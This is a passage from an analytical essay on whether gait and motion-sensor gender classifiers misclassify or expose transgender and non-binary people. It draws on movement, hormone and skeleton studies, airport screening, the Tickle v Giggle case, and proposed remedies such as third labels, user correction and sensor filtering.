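The most careful measurements of transgender people's movement come from speech therapy. For *Exploring Relationships Between Communication Features, Gender Attribution Ratings, and Quality of Life* (2019), Hardy recorded 20 trans women, 10 cisgender women and 10 cisgender men. Each participant sat on a raised stool, wearing reflective markers on the head, arms and upper body, and retold the story of a Pink Panther cartoon. Hardy turned the recorded movements into moving dots, scaled to the same body size. Twenty observers, who did not know that any of the speakers were transgender, judged clips of 30 to 45 seconds with sound only, dots only or both.

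When observers saw only the dots and had to choose "man", "woman" or "can't decide", they gave the same answer to a repeated clip only 60% of the time. Agreement between observers was 0.11, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Hardy dropped these judgements as unreliable, so they cannot show whether trans women gesture more like women or more like men.

Adding the dots to the sound made observers rate the speakers as slightly more masculine. Dawson (2020), in *Rehab Med researcher helps clients take pride in their voices*, reports two explanations from Hardy. Observers may have relied on stereotypes, or the trans women, nearly all of whom transitioned as adults, may have learned gestures that people consider masculine. The group averages do not support the second explanation. Adding the dots lowered femininity ratings by 0.7 points for trans women, 1.2 for cisgender women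 and 1.6 for cisgender men, on a scale where group averages ranged from about 13 for cisgender men to 33 for cisgender women. If the trans women's gestures had been the cause, their ratings should have fallen the most.

One direct measurement fits Hardy's suggestion better. Cisgender women moved their heads up and down by 493° in total during a clip, compared with 299° for trans women and 335° for cisgender men, and the difference between cisgender and trans women was statistically significant. A headset would record this nodding, although it comes from telling a story rather than walking. A classifier that relied on it might label many of these trans women male.

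### Footprints

For *Unveiling the Relationship Between Gait Patterns and Personality Traits in Transgender Populations* (2025), Kudtarkar, D'Souza and colleagues asked 30 trans men and 30 trans women in Bengaluru to walk across a sheet of paper, then measured the footprints with a ruler and a protractor.

Stride length and step length did not differ significantly between trans women and trans men. Left strides averaged 85.3 cm for trans women and 81.0 cm for trans men, and varied by about 12 cm within each group. The two groups also had almost the same average height, at 168.8 cm and 168.2 cm. People of similar height tend to take similar strides whatever their sex or gender, so the similarity may not show that transition had brought the groups closer together.

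Trans women did have longer feet than trans men, by 1.2 cm on average, and trans men had larger angles between some of their footprints. The difference in foot length matches recorded sex. The difference in angles may too, since Kudtarkar and colleagues say that cisgender women usually have larger foot angles than cisgender men, but they had no cisgender group of their own to confirm this. Without one, a difference between trans men and trans women is hard to interpret, because the two groups differ in both recorded sex and gender identity.

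The data also contain obvious faults. The participant table lists standard deviations where the average weights and ages should be, and the text repeats the error, giving the trans women an average weight of 15.3 kg and an average age of 9.2 years. The reported heights vary about twice as much as is usual among adults of one sex. The study is better evidence that such measurements are feasible than of what the results would be.

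### Changing a walk on purpose

If a classifier relies on learned movement, people should be able to change its output by walking differently. *Real-time and robust multiple-view gender classification using gait features in video surveillance* (2019), which presents a gender classifier, lists among gait's advantages that it is hard to falsify.

Lick, Johnson and Gill (2013), in *Deliberate Changes to Gendered Body Motion Influence Basic Social Perceptions*, tested this with human observers. They recorded four straight men, four gay men, four straight women and four lesbians walking on a treadmill. Each person walked in four ways: as usual, slightly faster, in a way typical of their own sex, and in a way typical of the other sex. Students then watched the walks as moving dots and labelled each one male or female. The table shows how often they were right, averaged over men and women.

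| Manner of walking | Straight walkers | Gay and lesbian walkers |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 81% | 59% |
| Faster | 73% | 53% |
| Typical of their own sex | 92% | 69% |
| Typical of the other sex | 72% | 43% |

Walkers in both groups could change how observers perceived them. Observers labelled gay men who walked in a feminine way as female 63% of the time. But when straight walkers imitated the other sex, observers still recognised their actual sex in 72% of cases, so something in their build or movement still revealed it. An older experiment by Runeson and Frykholm, cited by Lick and colleagues, found that observers readily noticed when walkers were pretending.

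The claim that gait is hard to falsify is too simple. The 2019 paper supports it by noting that mimicking another person's walk is difficult, which matters for software that identifies individuals. But to change a gender label, someone only has to walk in a way that looks more masculine or more feminine.

The low accuracy for gay and lesbian walkers when they walked as usual suggests that observers misjudge people whose movement is less typical of their sex. But each group had only four people, so one or two unusual walkers could account for much of the difference. Lick and colleagues do not say that any of the walkers were transgender, and a minute of acting on a treadmill is a poor model of how a trans woman walks every day after ten years of living as a woman. Software might also use cues that the students ignored.

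### What hormones change

Many trans men take testosterone, and many trans women take oestrogen, usually with a drug that blocks testosterone or stops the body making it. *The Impact of Gender-Affirming Hormone Therapy on Physical Performance* (Cheung, Zwickl and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies of people who began treatment after puberty. In the first year, trans men's lean mass, which is largely muscle, rises by about 10% and their grip strength by about 18%. Trans women lose 3% to 5% of their lean mass in the same period, and their fat mass rises by nearly 30%. In one study, the muscle area of trans women's thighs was 9% smaller after one year and 12% smaller after three.

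The changes can be faster in trans men. Seminara, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *Gender-Specific Early Modifications in Physical Performance and Body Composition*, tested 19 people before treatment and six months into it. The eight taking testosterone gained 3.5 kg of fat-free mass and could bench-press 13 kg more. The 11 on feminising treatment showed no significant change in strength or body composition, although their testosterone had fallen by more than 90%.

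Trans women's bodies also change over a longer period. *Longitudinal Performance Changes in Transgender Women Athletes* (Harper, Blagrove and colleagues, 2025) found that the race times of nine trans women runners were 14.6% slower after an average of 31 months on hormones. A recent review, described in GCN's *New study finds trans women have no physical fitness advantage*, found no significant difference between trans and cisgender women in fat mass, strength or peak oxygen use, although trans women had more lean mass in absolute terms.

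These studies did not measure how anyone walked. More muscle or fat plausibly changes the force of a footstep and the swing of an arm, which inertial sensors record, but nobody has shown by how much. Behaviour may also change. The people taking testosterone in Seminara's study reported nearly twice as much physical activity after six months as before, and a watch would record the increase even if their stride stayed the same.

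### What stays fixed in the skeleton

Hormones taken after puberty do not change height or the overall size of the skeleton, according to Cheung and colleagues. In *Shaping the Skeleton*, Boogers, Sikma and colleagues (2025) studied the skeleton's proportions by measuring shoulders and pelvises on scans of 243 transgender people aged 18 to 28. Some had not yet had any treatment, some had started hormones after puberty, and some had taken drugs that suppress puberty before starting hormones.

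Among untreated people, those recorded male at birth had shoulders 2.8 cm wider on average than those recorded female. Hormones started after puberty made no significant difference to shoulder width. Only trans women who had suppressed puberty at an early stage had narrower shoulders than untreated people recorded male. The difference was 1.3 cm after adjusting for height.

Treatment also left the pelvis mostly unchanged. Its greatest width did not differ significantly between treated and untreated people of the same recorded sex. The distance between two bony points deep inside the pelvis was 1.7 cm greater in trans women who had started hormones as adults, but that group included only 14 people. Cameras and phones also don't measure those points.

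Height accounts for more than half of the difference in shoulder width. Boogers and colleagues found a gap of 2.8 cm, which fell to 1.2 cm after they adjusted for height. Individual shoulder widths vary by about 2 cm, so by the formula used earlier for stride length, shoulder width alone would correctly predict recorded sex about 76% of the time, but only about 62% after adjusting for height. A gait model that rescales every skeleton, as Gabet's does, therefore loses part of this cue. How it labels transgender people then depends on how many of its other cues are fixed.

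Height may not affect trans men and trans women equally. *Growth and Adult Height Attainment in Danish Transgender Adolescents* followed 219 people who started treatment before the age of 18. Most trans girls reached a height within the normal range for girls, but half of the trans boys remained below the normal range for boys, mostly because they had finished their growth spurt before treatment. Software that used height would have more trouble recognising these trans boys as male than these trans girls as female.

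### Three hypotheses

This evidence leaves at least three possibilities open. A classifier may rely on the skeleton and body size, and so predict recorded sex. It may rely on learned movement, and so follow gender expression. Or it may use both, along with muscle, fat and daily routine, in which case its output could change during transition.

| Group | If it relies on the skeleton | If it relies on learned movement | If it relies on a mixture |
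|---|---|---|---|
| Trans women | Male, unless they suppressed puberty early | Female if they move like most women, male if older habits persist | Male at first, then female for some |
| Trans men | Female, with the same exception | Male if they move like most men, female if older habits persist | Female at first, then male for some |
| Non-binary people | Their recorded sex | Whichever label matches their manner | Either, and it may change |
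| Cisgender people with an unconventional manner | Correct | Often wrong | Wrong more often than for other cisgender people |

In the second column, the software labels a trans woman who walks the way she learned to as a boy "male", as it would if it relied on her skeleton. A test on people who have just begun to transition therefore could not distinguish the two hypotheses. Cisgender people whose way of moving is unusual for their sex are more informative, because the hypotheses predict different labels for them.

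*Nonbinary Systems* (2020) critiques research that assigns gender to planetary scientists from their first names. It points out that such methods either put non-binary people in one of two categories or leave them out. Motion software could also leave people out if its developer set it to give no answer when confidence was low, but this would not give anyone a correct label.

A simple model shows how wide a range of outcomes the mixture hypothesis covers. As before, let *d* be the number of standard deviations between the average scores of men and women, with the cut-off halfway between them. Let *f* be the share of that gap that comes from traits that never change, such as shoulder width, and 1 − *f* the share that comes from traits that can change. Let *c* be how far a group of trans women have moved on the traits that can change, from 0 (typical of men) to 1 (typical of women).

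Before transition, their average score is the same as men's, which is *d*/2 below the cut-off. Transition raises it by *c*(1 − *f*) of the whole gap. If trans women's scores are as spread out as everyone else's, then

share labelled female = Φ(d × [c(1 − f) − ½]).

The same formula gives the share of trans men labelled male. The table shows the results for two classifiers that differ in their accuracy for cisgender people, assuming that trans people's changeable traits have changed completely (*c* = 1).

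| Share of the signal that is fixed (*f*) | Correct for trans people, 84% classifier | Correct for trans people, 98% classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 16% | 2% |
| Three quarters | 31% | 16% |
| Half | 50% | 50% |
| One quarter | 69% | 84% |
| None | 84% | 98% |

Improving a classifier's accuracy for cisgender people can reduce its accuracy for transgender people. If three quarters of the signal is fixed, raising accuracy for cisgender people from 84% to 98% lowers it for transgender people from 31% to 16%, because the weaker classifier got some transgender people right only by making more random errors.

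The formula also implies that labels would change during transition. With the 98% classifier and a quarter of the signal fixed, the share of trans women labelled female would be 2% before transition, 31% halfway through and 84% at the end. Sam's phone could label him female in January and male two years later, with no change in the software. If muscle matters, trans men's labels might change sooner than trans women's, because testosterone acts faster.

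The value of *f* is unknown for every system described so far, and it probably differs between sensors. It may be high for Gabet's skeleton model, which worked almost as well on people standing still. In Apple's recordings of a resting wrist, heartbeat vibrations may depend on weight and muscle, and hormones alter both. Sensori may pick up daily routine as well as build, so it is the most likely of the three to fit the mixture hypothesis.

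*Sex differences and athletic performance* gives another reason for caution about all of these predictions. It warns that researchers cannot simply apply differences between cisgender men and women to transgender people, whose bodies may differ from those of both groups. The model above does this when it places trans women on a line between average men and average women. Some trans women may have combinations of traits that were rare in the training data, and a classifier's output for such combinations is hard to predict.

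### How the predictions compare with faces

The 2019 face services correctly classified 87.3% of trans women and 70.5% of trans men. A classifier that returned recorded sex would have misclassified nearly all of them, so the services clearly used traits that people can change, such as hair, make-up or facial hair. In the model, their results correspond to a fixed share of at most about 0.2 for trans women and 0.4 for trans men.

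A skeleton recording doesn't capture styling. A trans man on testosterone may grow a beard, which a face classifier can use, but his shoulders stay as they were. If motion systems rely mainly on the skeleton, they would do much worse on transgender people than the face services did, and the evidence from faces would understate the problem. They would also misclassify trans women and trans men about equally often, unless they used height. In that case, they might again misclassify trans men more often.

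If classification depends mostly on learned movement, motion systems might do better than face services for some transgender people and worse for many cisgender people. A trans woman whom face software labels male because of her jaw might walk like most women, while a butch cisgender woman whom it labels correctly might not. The two kinds of system would then misgender different people at similar rates.

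The second premise is therefore only partly supported for trans men and trans women. Motion systems will probably misclassify many of them if they rely on bone structure, but existing evidence does not show how much the systems do so.

### A study that could decide

A decisive study would need cisgender and transgender men and women in the same laboratory. *Strength, power and aerobic capacity of transgender athletes* (2024) shows that researchers can recruit all four groups. Its participants were 19 cisgender men, 12 trans men, 23 trans women and 21 cisgender women. A gait study should also include non-binary people and cisgender people whose manner is unconventional for their sex. It should include some people who suppressed puberty early, because their skeletons differ from those of people who transitioned as adults.

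A sample of 20 trans women, the number Hardy recruited, would be enough to distinguish a classifier that labels 50% of trans women as female from one that labels 2% or 98% that way. Distinguishing a fixed share of 50% from one of 40% would take closer to 100 people in each group.

Researchers would ask each participant separately for the sex recorded at birth and for their gender identity, allowing answers other than "man" and "woman". They would also record hormone use, age at transition, height and weight. To measure gender expression, they could ask participants to rate their own manner and have observers rate their walks shown as moving dots. Recording these answers separately would let researchers score the same classifier output against sex, identity and expression.

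Participants would then walk in front of a depth camera while carrying a phone and wearing a watch and a headset, so that all the sensors could be compared on the same people. They would also stand still, and repeat the walk in a more masculine and a more feminine manner, as Lick's walkers did. The classifiers should be finished before the study begins, because training them on the participants would mean the test no longer showed how existing products behave.

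Transgender participants who are about to start hormones would need a recording before treatment and more at, for example, six months, one year, two years and three years. Seminara and colleagues enrolled 25 people and lost six within half a year, so a three-year study should recruit many more people than it needs at the end. Cisgender participants should return on the same schedule. Otherwise, a software update, new shoes or three years of ageing could look like an effect of transition. A week of watch data at each visit would show whether changes in routine also alter the label.

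For each group and visit, the researchers should publish how many people received each label and the distribution of their scores. If the software relies on the skeleton, trans women's scores should stay close to cisgender men's at every visit and hardly change when the women deliberately walk differently. If it relies mostly on learned movement, deliberately walking differently should immediately change everyone's scores, including those of cisgender people. A gradual change over months in people on hormones, but not in the comparison groups, would suggest that the software relies on a mixture of the two. Hormones and habits may change together, so the researchers would also need some transgender participants who live as their gender without taking hormones.

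## Which harms carry over

The third premise is that motion systems will do the same harm as earlier gender recognition. Knowing exactly whom motion systems misclassify would not tell us what harm follows. Evidence about the earlier harm ranges from court findings to fears about machines nobody had built yet, and it should not all carry the same weight.

### Thirteen interviews about gender recognition

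For *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?*, Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham (2018) interviewed 13 transgender people by phone. Three of the participants worked in technology. The researchers described possible uses of gender recognition in marketing, security and robots, and asked participants to imagine the software getting their gender right or wrong.

All 13 had serious concerns, and none could think of a benefit to the people using such a system. They disagreed about how much a wrong label would hurt. Seven expected it to feel worse than being misgendered by a person, three expected it to feel the same, and three better. Some of the seven said that people treat computers as objective, or that they might not be able to correct a program the way they could correct a person. Two of those who expected it to feel better said they would blame the design.

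These answers are predictions. Participants had been misgendered by strangers, by callers who could only hear them, and by online forms with two options. One described wearing longer clothes or leaning forward to hide his chest. Hamidi and colleagues cite research linking misgendering by other people to stigma and social exclusion. Distress at being misgendered is therefore well documented, but participants in these interviews feared, and had not experienced, distress at a label from recognition software.

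Participants also feared losing their jobs or being attacked if software exposed them as transgender. One imagined detectors at the doors of public toilets. Another worried that software would mark transgender people as frauds, because people already accuse them of "catfishing", or luring someone into a relationship with a false online identity.

One fear had already partly come true. News reports had described advertising screens that analysed passers-by without telling them, which the public discovered only when a billboard malfunctioned and exposed its program. One participant recalled such an incident, in which the software was guessing age and gender. These accounts document the practice but not any injury to a transgender person.

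The interviews cannot show how common these views are, because they covered only thirteen volunteers, recruited mainly through Facebook groups, personal contacts and community centres. They are more useful for identifying which harms to look for.

### Body scanners at American airports

Airport body scanners have caused trouble for transgender travellers without inferring anyone's gender. On the older American system, an officer looked at each passenger and pressed a blue or pink button to scan them as male or female, according to the trade publication HSToday. Officers said that transgender passengers might then set off an alarm, depending on their transition. An alarm can lead to a pat-down and a test for traces of explosives.

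The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked into the problem in 2022. In *Aviation Security*, GAO's testimony to a House subcommittee, Sherman (2023) reports that officials at four airports and representatives of seven outside organisations all said the scanners could send some passengers, including transgender people, to extra screening more often. Sherman adds that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, had collected no data on these referrals but had begun taking steps to do so by the time of the testimony.

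The harm has been documented, but not how often it occurs. Most of the incidents ProPublica reviewed for a 2019 investigation began with a scanner alarm, but that does not show how many transgender travellers pass through without setting one off. *Know Your Rights*, an advocacy guide from the National Center for Transgender Equality, warns that screening can "out" people but adds that most of the time they get through without incident.

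In June 2023, TSA introduced a scanner algorithm that does not depend on gender, and it says this halved the rate of false alarms. TSA's *Transgender/Non-Binary/Gender Nonconforming* describes the update as also improving security, so dropping the gender setting may not explain the whole reduction in false alarms. The update shows that the scanners could work without the setting. Whether they still use this algorithm in 2026 is unclear.

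The rules for pat-downs have since become stricter. In 2024, travellers could ask for an officer of the gender they identified with. Under a policy introduced in February 2025, pat-downs depend on the "biological sex" of both traveller and officer, according to internal documents described by WSB-TV. In a statement quoted by Fox News, the agency said that male officers search male passengers and female officers search female passengers. A male officer may therefore search a trans woman who sets off an alarm. Transgender Law Center's *Traveling While Trans* (2026) still lists airport screening as something for transgender travellers to prepare for.

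### A selfie check on an app for women

*Tickle v Giggle* is an Australian court case about Giggle for Girls, a social app for women that used gender recognition to control who could join. According to the trial judgment, *Tickle v Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd (No 2)* (Bromwich, 2024), new users gave a phone number and took a selfie, which Kairos software classified as female or male with a stated accuracy of 94%. Sall Grover, the app's founder, testified that this level kept out most men while reducing the risk of rejecting women whose selfies were poor.

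Roxanne Tickle, a trans woman whose birth certificate records her as female, joined in February 2021 after the software accepted her selfie. Several months later, probably in September, Grover looked at the same selfie, took Tickle for a man and blocked her from posting, though she could still read posts. Tickle emailed to ask for technical help, received one friendly reply asking for her phone number, and then sent six more emails that Grover did not answer.

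In this case, a person was responsible for refusing Tickle access. The software had given her the label that matched her gender. If it had predicted recorded sex more reliably, it might have rejected her on the first day.

Bromwich found indirect discrimination, because requiring users to look like cisgender women disadvantaged transgender women, and awarded Tickle A$10,000. He rejected the direct discrimination claim because the evidence did not show that Grover knew Tickle was transgender. On appeal, three judges found two acts of direct discrimination, one when Grover excluded Tickle and one when she refused to readmit her (Federal Court of Australia, *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle*, 2026). Both were based on Tickle's gender-related appearance in the selfie. The judges raised the award to A$20,000, partly because of Grover's conduct.

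Grover then sought permission to appeal to the High Court of Australia, the country's highest court. *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle* (2026), the court's record, shows that it dealt with the application on 10 September 2026. The judges refused permission, according to *Routine name check of transgender person unlawful* (2026), a post on the legal blog Law and Religion Australia, whose author thinks the appeal ruling was wrong. The author points out that such a refusal sets no precedent of its own but leaves the May ruling standing.

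The trial evidence also suggests that the software could have harmed women without anyone noticing. If it was 94% accurate for women, it would have turned away 60 of every 1,000 who applied. Giggle received no notice of these rejections, nobody counted the women who gave up, and the daily human review covered only people the software had admitted. A rejected woman could send an email, but Grover testified that the address received hundreds or even thousands of messages at a time, mostly abuse from men, which staff routinely deleted or left unread.

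Another recent Australian case concerned exposure but involved no recognition software. Law and Religion Australia describes a health worker, known as HGY, who applied for an internal transfer and had to list any previous names for a routine check. HGY's former names were typically female and the current ones typically male, and the person who asked for the list would sit on the interview panel. HGY feared being outed and then harassed. In September 2026, a New South Wales tribunal found indirect discrimination and awarded A$35,000. The blog's author disputes this decision too.

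### What the record supports for movement

The table separates what has happened with earlier checks from what might happen if someone used movement to infer gender.

| Harm | Earlier gender checks | Inference from movement |
|---|---|---|
| Distress at a wrong label | Documented for people and forms; a reported fear for software | Projected |
| Extra searches | Documented at airports, frequency unknown | Projected |
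| Refusal of access | Documented in *Tickle v Giggle*, by a person | Projected |
| Exposure as transgender | Documented for a name check; a reported fear for software | Projected |
| Police profiling | A reported fear for software | Projected |
| Commercial profiling | Use on billboards documented; harm to transgender people a reported fear | Projected |

Every entry in the last column is a projection, partly because it is not established that anyone uses gender inference from gait or motion sensors on the public. Krohn writes that gait software can already classify gender and that it is already in use at some sites, but the use Krohn describes is identification, not gender classification.

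The main example is Watrix, a Chinese company that supplies police in Beijing and Shanghai. An operator gives its software a clip of a suspect walking, and the software searches camera footage for the same person. Watrix states an accuracy of 94% for recognising individuals, not gender. An Israeli competitor, FST Biometrics, closed after technical problems and internal disputes.

An identification system could still infer gender internally, where outsiders would have trouble detecting it. Ovalle and colleagues note that engineers treat gender as a "soft biometric", a trait that cannot identify anyone on its own but helps a system do so. Suppose a database holds 10,000 people, half of them women. If the software first classifies a walker as female, it has only 5,000 candidates left to compare.

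That shortcut can fail for transgender people. If the database takes gender from passports and the software infers it from gait, the system may search for a trans woman with a female passport among the men and miss her record. At a locked door, she would be refused entry. If the software had also supplied the stored label, it could make the same mistake twice and still find her. So the harm would depend on the source of the stored label as well as on the classifier's accuracy.

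### Labels that nobody sees

Distress at being misgendered is the harm least likely to carry over unchanged. A man hears a shop assistant call him "madam", but he may never learn that software has labelled his phone data as a woman's, and the label can't distress him if he doesn't know about it. The distress would return if a device used the label to choose a form of address or an advertisement, although he would see only the result and might not guess the cause.

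The same secrecy makes mistakes harder to correct, which already worried participants in the 2018 interviews. Tickle noticed that she could no longer post, but a person whose insurer or landlord received a wrong label along with hundreds of other data points would have much less evidence of the mistake.

Movement is also harder to control than a picture. One of Hamidi and colleagues' interviewees angled his jaw in photographs to look more masculine, and several valued the control that online profiles gave them. Lick's walkers changed how observers saw them for a minute or so on a treadmill, but nobody can control every wrist movement that way for a week.

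People know when they have sent a selfie, and they can refuse to send one. Accelerometers, by contrast, are "often invisibly embedded into consumer devices", according to a description quoted by Ovalle and colleagues. Someone who installs a step counter expects it to read the sensor, but has little reason to expect the readings to reveal sex. Leaving the device at home prevents the recording, but also means going without everything else the device does.

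People have even less choice about being labelled when the system uses cameras. According to Ovalle and colleagues, engineers claim that gait has the advantage that a system can capture it from far away, at low resolution and without the walker's cooperation. These properties are useful to police looking for a suspect, but they also mean that a person who didn't want to be labelled would have to stay off the street.

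Krohn fears that police would use gait software to single out people who move in unexpected ways, and cites as a precedent New York's 1976 "walking while trans" ban, which was repealed in February 2021. The law let police treat transgender women as suspected prostitutes because of their clothes or harmless behaviour. Krohn also cites a 2011 survey in which 22% of transgender Americans reported harassment by law enforcement.

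The history makes misuse plausible, but a gender classifier alone would not pick out unusual walkers, because it labels everyone "female" or "male". To single out transgender people, someone would have to compare that label with another record, such as a passport or the gender a user entered in an app.

### How an accurate system exposes people

A hypothetical app has 10,000 users, including 100 transgender men and women. All users truthfully declare their gender when they sign up. The company also infers sex from movement, using a classifier that returns the recorded sex of 97% of people, whether or not they are transgender, which is roughly the accuracy that Sensori's results in Britain imply. The company flags every user whose declared gender and inferred sex differ.

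Of the 9,900 cisgender users, the classifier gets 3% wrong, so the check flags 297 of them. Of the 100 transgender users, it returns the recorded sex of 97, and the check flags them all because their recorded sex differs from the gender they declared. The company ends up with a list of 394 people, about a quarter of whom are transgender, compared with 1% of all its users.

The 297 cisgender people are on the list because the classifier was wrong about them. The 97 transgender people are there because it did exactly what its developers trained it to do. Making it more accurate would shorten the list mainly by removing cisgender people:

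| Accuracy on recorded sex | Cisgender users flagged | Transgender users flagged | Share of flagged users who are transgender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 990 | 90 | 8% |
| 97% | 297 | 97 | 25% |
| 99% | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 100 | 91% |

In general, if *s* is the share of users who are transgender and *a* is the accuracy on recorded sex,

share of flagged users who are transgender = sa / [sa + (1 − s)(1 − a)].

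When *a* equals 1 − *s*, a flagged user is as likely to be transgender as not. As *a* rises above that value, flagged users are increasingly likely to be transgender, so the check becomes a better detector of transgender people even if its builders did not intend it to be one.

Even the 97% version could expose individuals if the company combined it with other information it held. Suppose half of the flagged transgender users had changed the first name on their account, but only one in 100 of the flagged cisgender users had. A list of flagged users with changed names would contain about 48 transgender people and three cisgender people. HGY's case shows how much harm one colleague can do with a former name.

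The example assumes that the classifier returns recorded sex as reliably for transgender people as for everyone else, which no one has tested. If hormones or habits led it to return the recorded sex of only half of the transgender users, the check would flag 50 of them among 347 users, or 14%. A classifier that matched gender identity for 97% of both groups would flag three transgender users among 300. Being flagged would then reveal nothing about whether someone is transgender, because transgender people would be no more common on the list than among all users.

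The check would flag every non-binary user who declared their gender accurately. They could avoid this only by giving a false answer when they signed up.

Researchers have already tried to detect transition from faces. According to Ovalle and colleagues, Mahalingam and Ricanek used videos that transgender people had posted on YouTube to study whether software could tell if someone had taken hormones. Critics objected that the people in the videos had not consented, and that software able to tell transgender from cisgender people could help harassers and governments. The lack of consent is documented, but persecution using the software remains a fear. A motion system could create a similar risk without videos of transition, by comparing a sex classifier's output with people's declared genders.

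### Whether self-report would do as well

Engineers and researchers give several reasons for inferring gender or sex. Hamidi and colleagues list better-adapted devices, marketing research and police surveillance. Ovalle and colleagues mention protecting stolen phones and using gait analysis to diagnose and monitor neurological, cardiac and age-related disorders. Some of these uses don't depend on gender. A phone that locks when a stranger carries it has to recognise its owner's walk, and a clinic looking for early signs of disease has to measure the patient's walk.

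In health research, the case for inferring sex is stronger but narrow. Gabet's team used sex as an early check on whether their model had captured anything about the body, which only works if researchers already know the participants' sex. Inference could be useful for an old, anonymous dataset that has no sex field and whose participants can't be contacted. It could also reveal that a recording belongs to someone else, such as a husband who wore his wife's watch. But if the file held participants' gender and the model predicted recorded sex, looking for such mix-ups would also flag transgender participants, and a researcher who changed their entries to match the model would introduce errors.

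When researchers can still reach participants, asking them about sex or gender is better than inferring it from movement. Researchers can ask separately about sex recorded at birth, gender identity and hormone treatment, which may matter more than the other two in a study of muscle or bone. A movement model gives only one of two labels, and some of those labels are wrong. Device makers and advertisers can usually ask too, and a customer's preference not to answer is a reason to leave the field empty.

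Self-report works least well when people have a reason to lie. Grover testified that soon after Giggle's test version appeared in February 2020, it received more than 5,000 applications from people she judged to be men. She also testified that several men had created profiles before the selfie check was in place. A self-declaration would not have stopped them. Grover also wanted to exclude everyone recorded male at birth, so she would have considered a check that excluded transgender women a success. The objection to such a check is therefore about whether the rule itself is fair or lawful, which measuring accuracy cannot settle.

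The check would work poorly for a company that only wants to catch people who lie about their gender. If 50 impostors joined the 10,000 truthful users in the example, a check with 97% accuracy would catch about 48 of them. But it would flag about 442 people in total, nearly nine out of ten of whom had told the truth. A truthful cisgender user would have a 3% chance of being flagged and a truthful transgender user a 97% chance, much as the man who worried about accusations of catfishing had feared.

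## Remedies in design and in law

A program with two labels is always wrong about a non-binary person's gender, so an obvious remedy is to add a third. Other proposals would let people correct the label, remove clues to sex from the recording, or stop inferring gender altogether. The law requires or forbids some of these measures. The remedies address different errors and harms, and some reduce one harm while increasing another.

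### A third label

In *Gender Classification and Bias Mitigation in Facial Images*, Wu, Protopapas and colleagues (2020) started with a two-label classifier that correctly labelled 94.37% of the faces in a standard collection. Its accuracy fell to 51.67% on 1,260 new photographs, 510 of which showed non-binary people. They then retrained it with "non-binary" as a third label. Their best system correctly labelled 91.97% of the non-binary faces (the figure Krohn cites), 90.02% of the men's and 88.65% of the women's.

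The photographs of non-binary people show only 67 individuals, all public figures from a Wikipedia list, with about 30 pictures each. The paper gives the number of photographs used for training and testing, but not whether the same people appear in both sets. If the team split the pictures at random, nearly everyone in the test set was also in the training set. The network could then have scored well by recognising those 67 faces, which would not help it classify other people.

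With a third label, a system can also misgender men and women as non-binary. The best system made 121 errors, 80 of them on the 750 photographs of men and women. If half of those 80 errors were "non-binary" labels, then at the same error rates, in a population of 10,000 that includes 100 non-binary people, the system would label 92 people non-binary correctly and about 530 men and women non-binary wrongly.

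In an interview with VentureBeat, Keyes objected that the paper treats non-binary people as a third gender between men and women, although they look and live in many different ways. Keyes also said celebrities were a poor sample, and compared the method to correcting a bias against women by adding pictures only of women with pigtails. Wu and colleagues concede part of the objection, writing that gender is not necessarily tied to appearance and that some non-binary people keep their gender private. No classifier could identify those people from their faces or the way they walk, however many examples its developers collected.

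More inclusive data could help trans men and women, but only if the recordings distinguish them from other people with a similar build or manner. Suppose 95 cisgender women and five trans men have gaits that the software cannot tell apart. A classifier trained on all of them will label everyone in the group female and mislabel the five men. If the developer copies the men's recordings 20 times to give them more weight, the classifier will label everyone male and mislabel the 95 women.

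### What inclusive data can cost

Mahalingam and Ricanek collected YouTube transition videos without the consent of the people in them, an example of how gathering such data can harm the people it describes. Quaresmini and Zanotti report that the collection is no longer available. Other researchers therefore can't use it to check or improve a classifier, and its withdrawal doesn't delete any copies already made.

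Removing names would not solve the problem for motion data. *MIRAGE* (Carr, Che and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that identified 55,541 headset users with 94% accuracy from 100 seconds of head and hand movement. If a research group published nameless headset recordings of 200 transgender volunteers, someone with a named game recording of one volunteer might match the two and learn that the person is transgender. Matching a headset recording to a video of someone walking would be harder.

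*SoK* (Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 papers on privacy and headset motion, suggests controlled access for data too sensitive to publish. Researchers would apply to use the data, get ethical approval where necessary and accept conditions on use and security. This would reduce the risk to volunteers, but fewer people could check the results.

### Letting people correct the label

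Quaresmini and Zanotti model their remedy on conversation, where a misgendered person can say so. Their face classifier shows the user its predicted label and waits five seconds for a correction. If the user types nothing, it keeps the prediction.

The program keeps its original label if the user types something it does not recognise. An agender person who enters "agender" would get the original label back unless the developer had added that word to the program's three labels. The program also treats anyone who looks away for five seconds as having agreed to the label.

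A person can correct the program only after it has misgendered them. In a Canadian survey that Quaresmini and Zanotti cite, 59% of non-binary respondents reported being misgendered every day, and the program would give them one more mistake to correct. Quaresmini and Zanotti acknowledge that placing this burden on marginalised people may itself be unjust.

They also say that companies should never use the output to decide whether someone gets a service or an advantage, such as a discounted ticket for women. An online clothes shop could still use it to choose which section a customer sees first. This rule would prohibit the selfie check in *Tickle v Giggle* and remove most of the incentive to enter a false answer.

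Quaresmini and Zanotti accept that their method makes gender recognition slower and less automatic, but defend it as fairer than leaving the prediction uncorrected. That is a good reply to someone who wants fully automatic recognition, but a weak one to the objection that the company could simply ask users their gender. If the user answers, the prediction is unnecessary. The prediction affects the result only when the user does not answer, and then nobody has checked it.

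The method fails completely when people never see the label. Quaresmini and Zanotti expect it to work mainly in phone apps, where the user is looking at the screen. A person walking past a camera has no such screen, and someone whose step counter sends data to an advertiser does not know there is anything to correct.

Even a successful correction can create a new risk. If a company stores both the inferred label "female" and the correction "man", it has a record suggesting that the user may be transgender. A safer design would delete the prediction as soon as the user corrected it and prevent the software from making another.

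### Removing clues to sex from motion data

A phone could alter its sensor readings so that a fitness app can still recognise walking but can no longer infer the walker's sex. Boutet, Frindel and colleagues (2020), in *DYSAN*, built a filter of this kind from three neural networks. The first alters the readings. The second tries to infer gender from the altered readings, and the third tries to recognise the activity, such as running or climbing stairs. In simplified form, training adjusts the first network to make this quantity as small as possible:

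J = α(½ − E_gender) + λE_activity + βD

E_gender is the second network's error rate, averaged over men and women, and E_activity is the third network's error rate. D measures how much the filter changes the readings. The weights α, λ and β add up to 1 and set how much privacy counts relative to usefulness.

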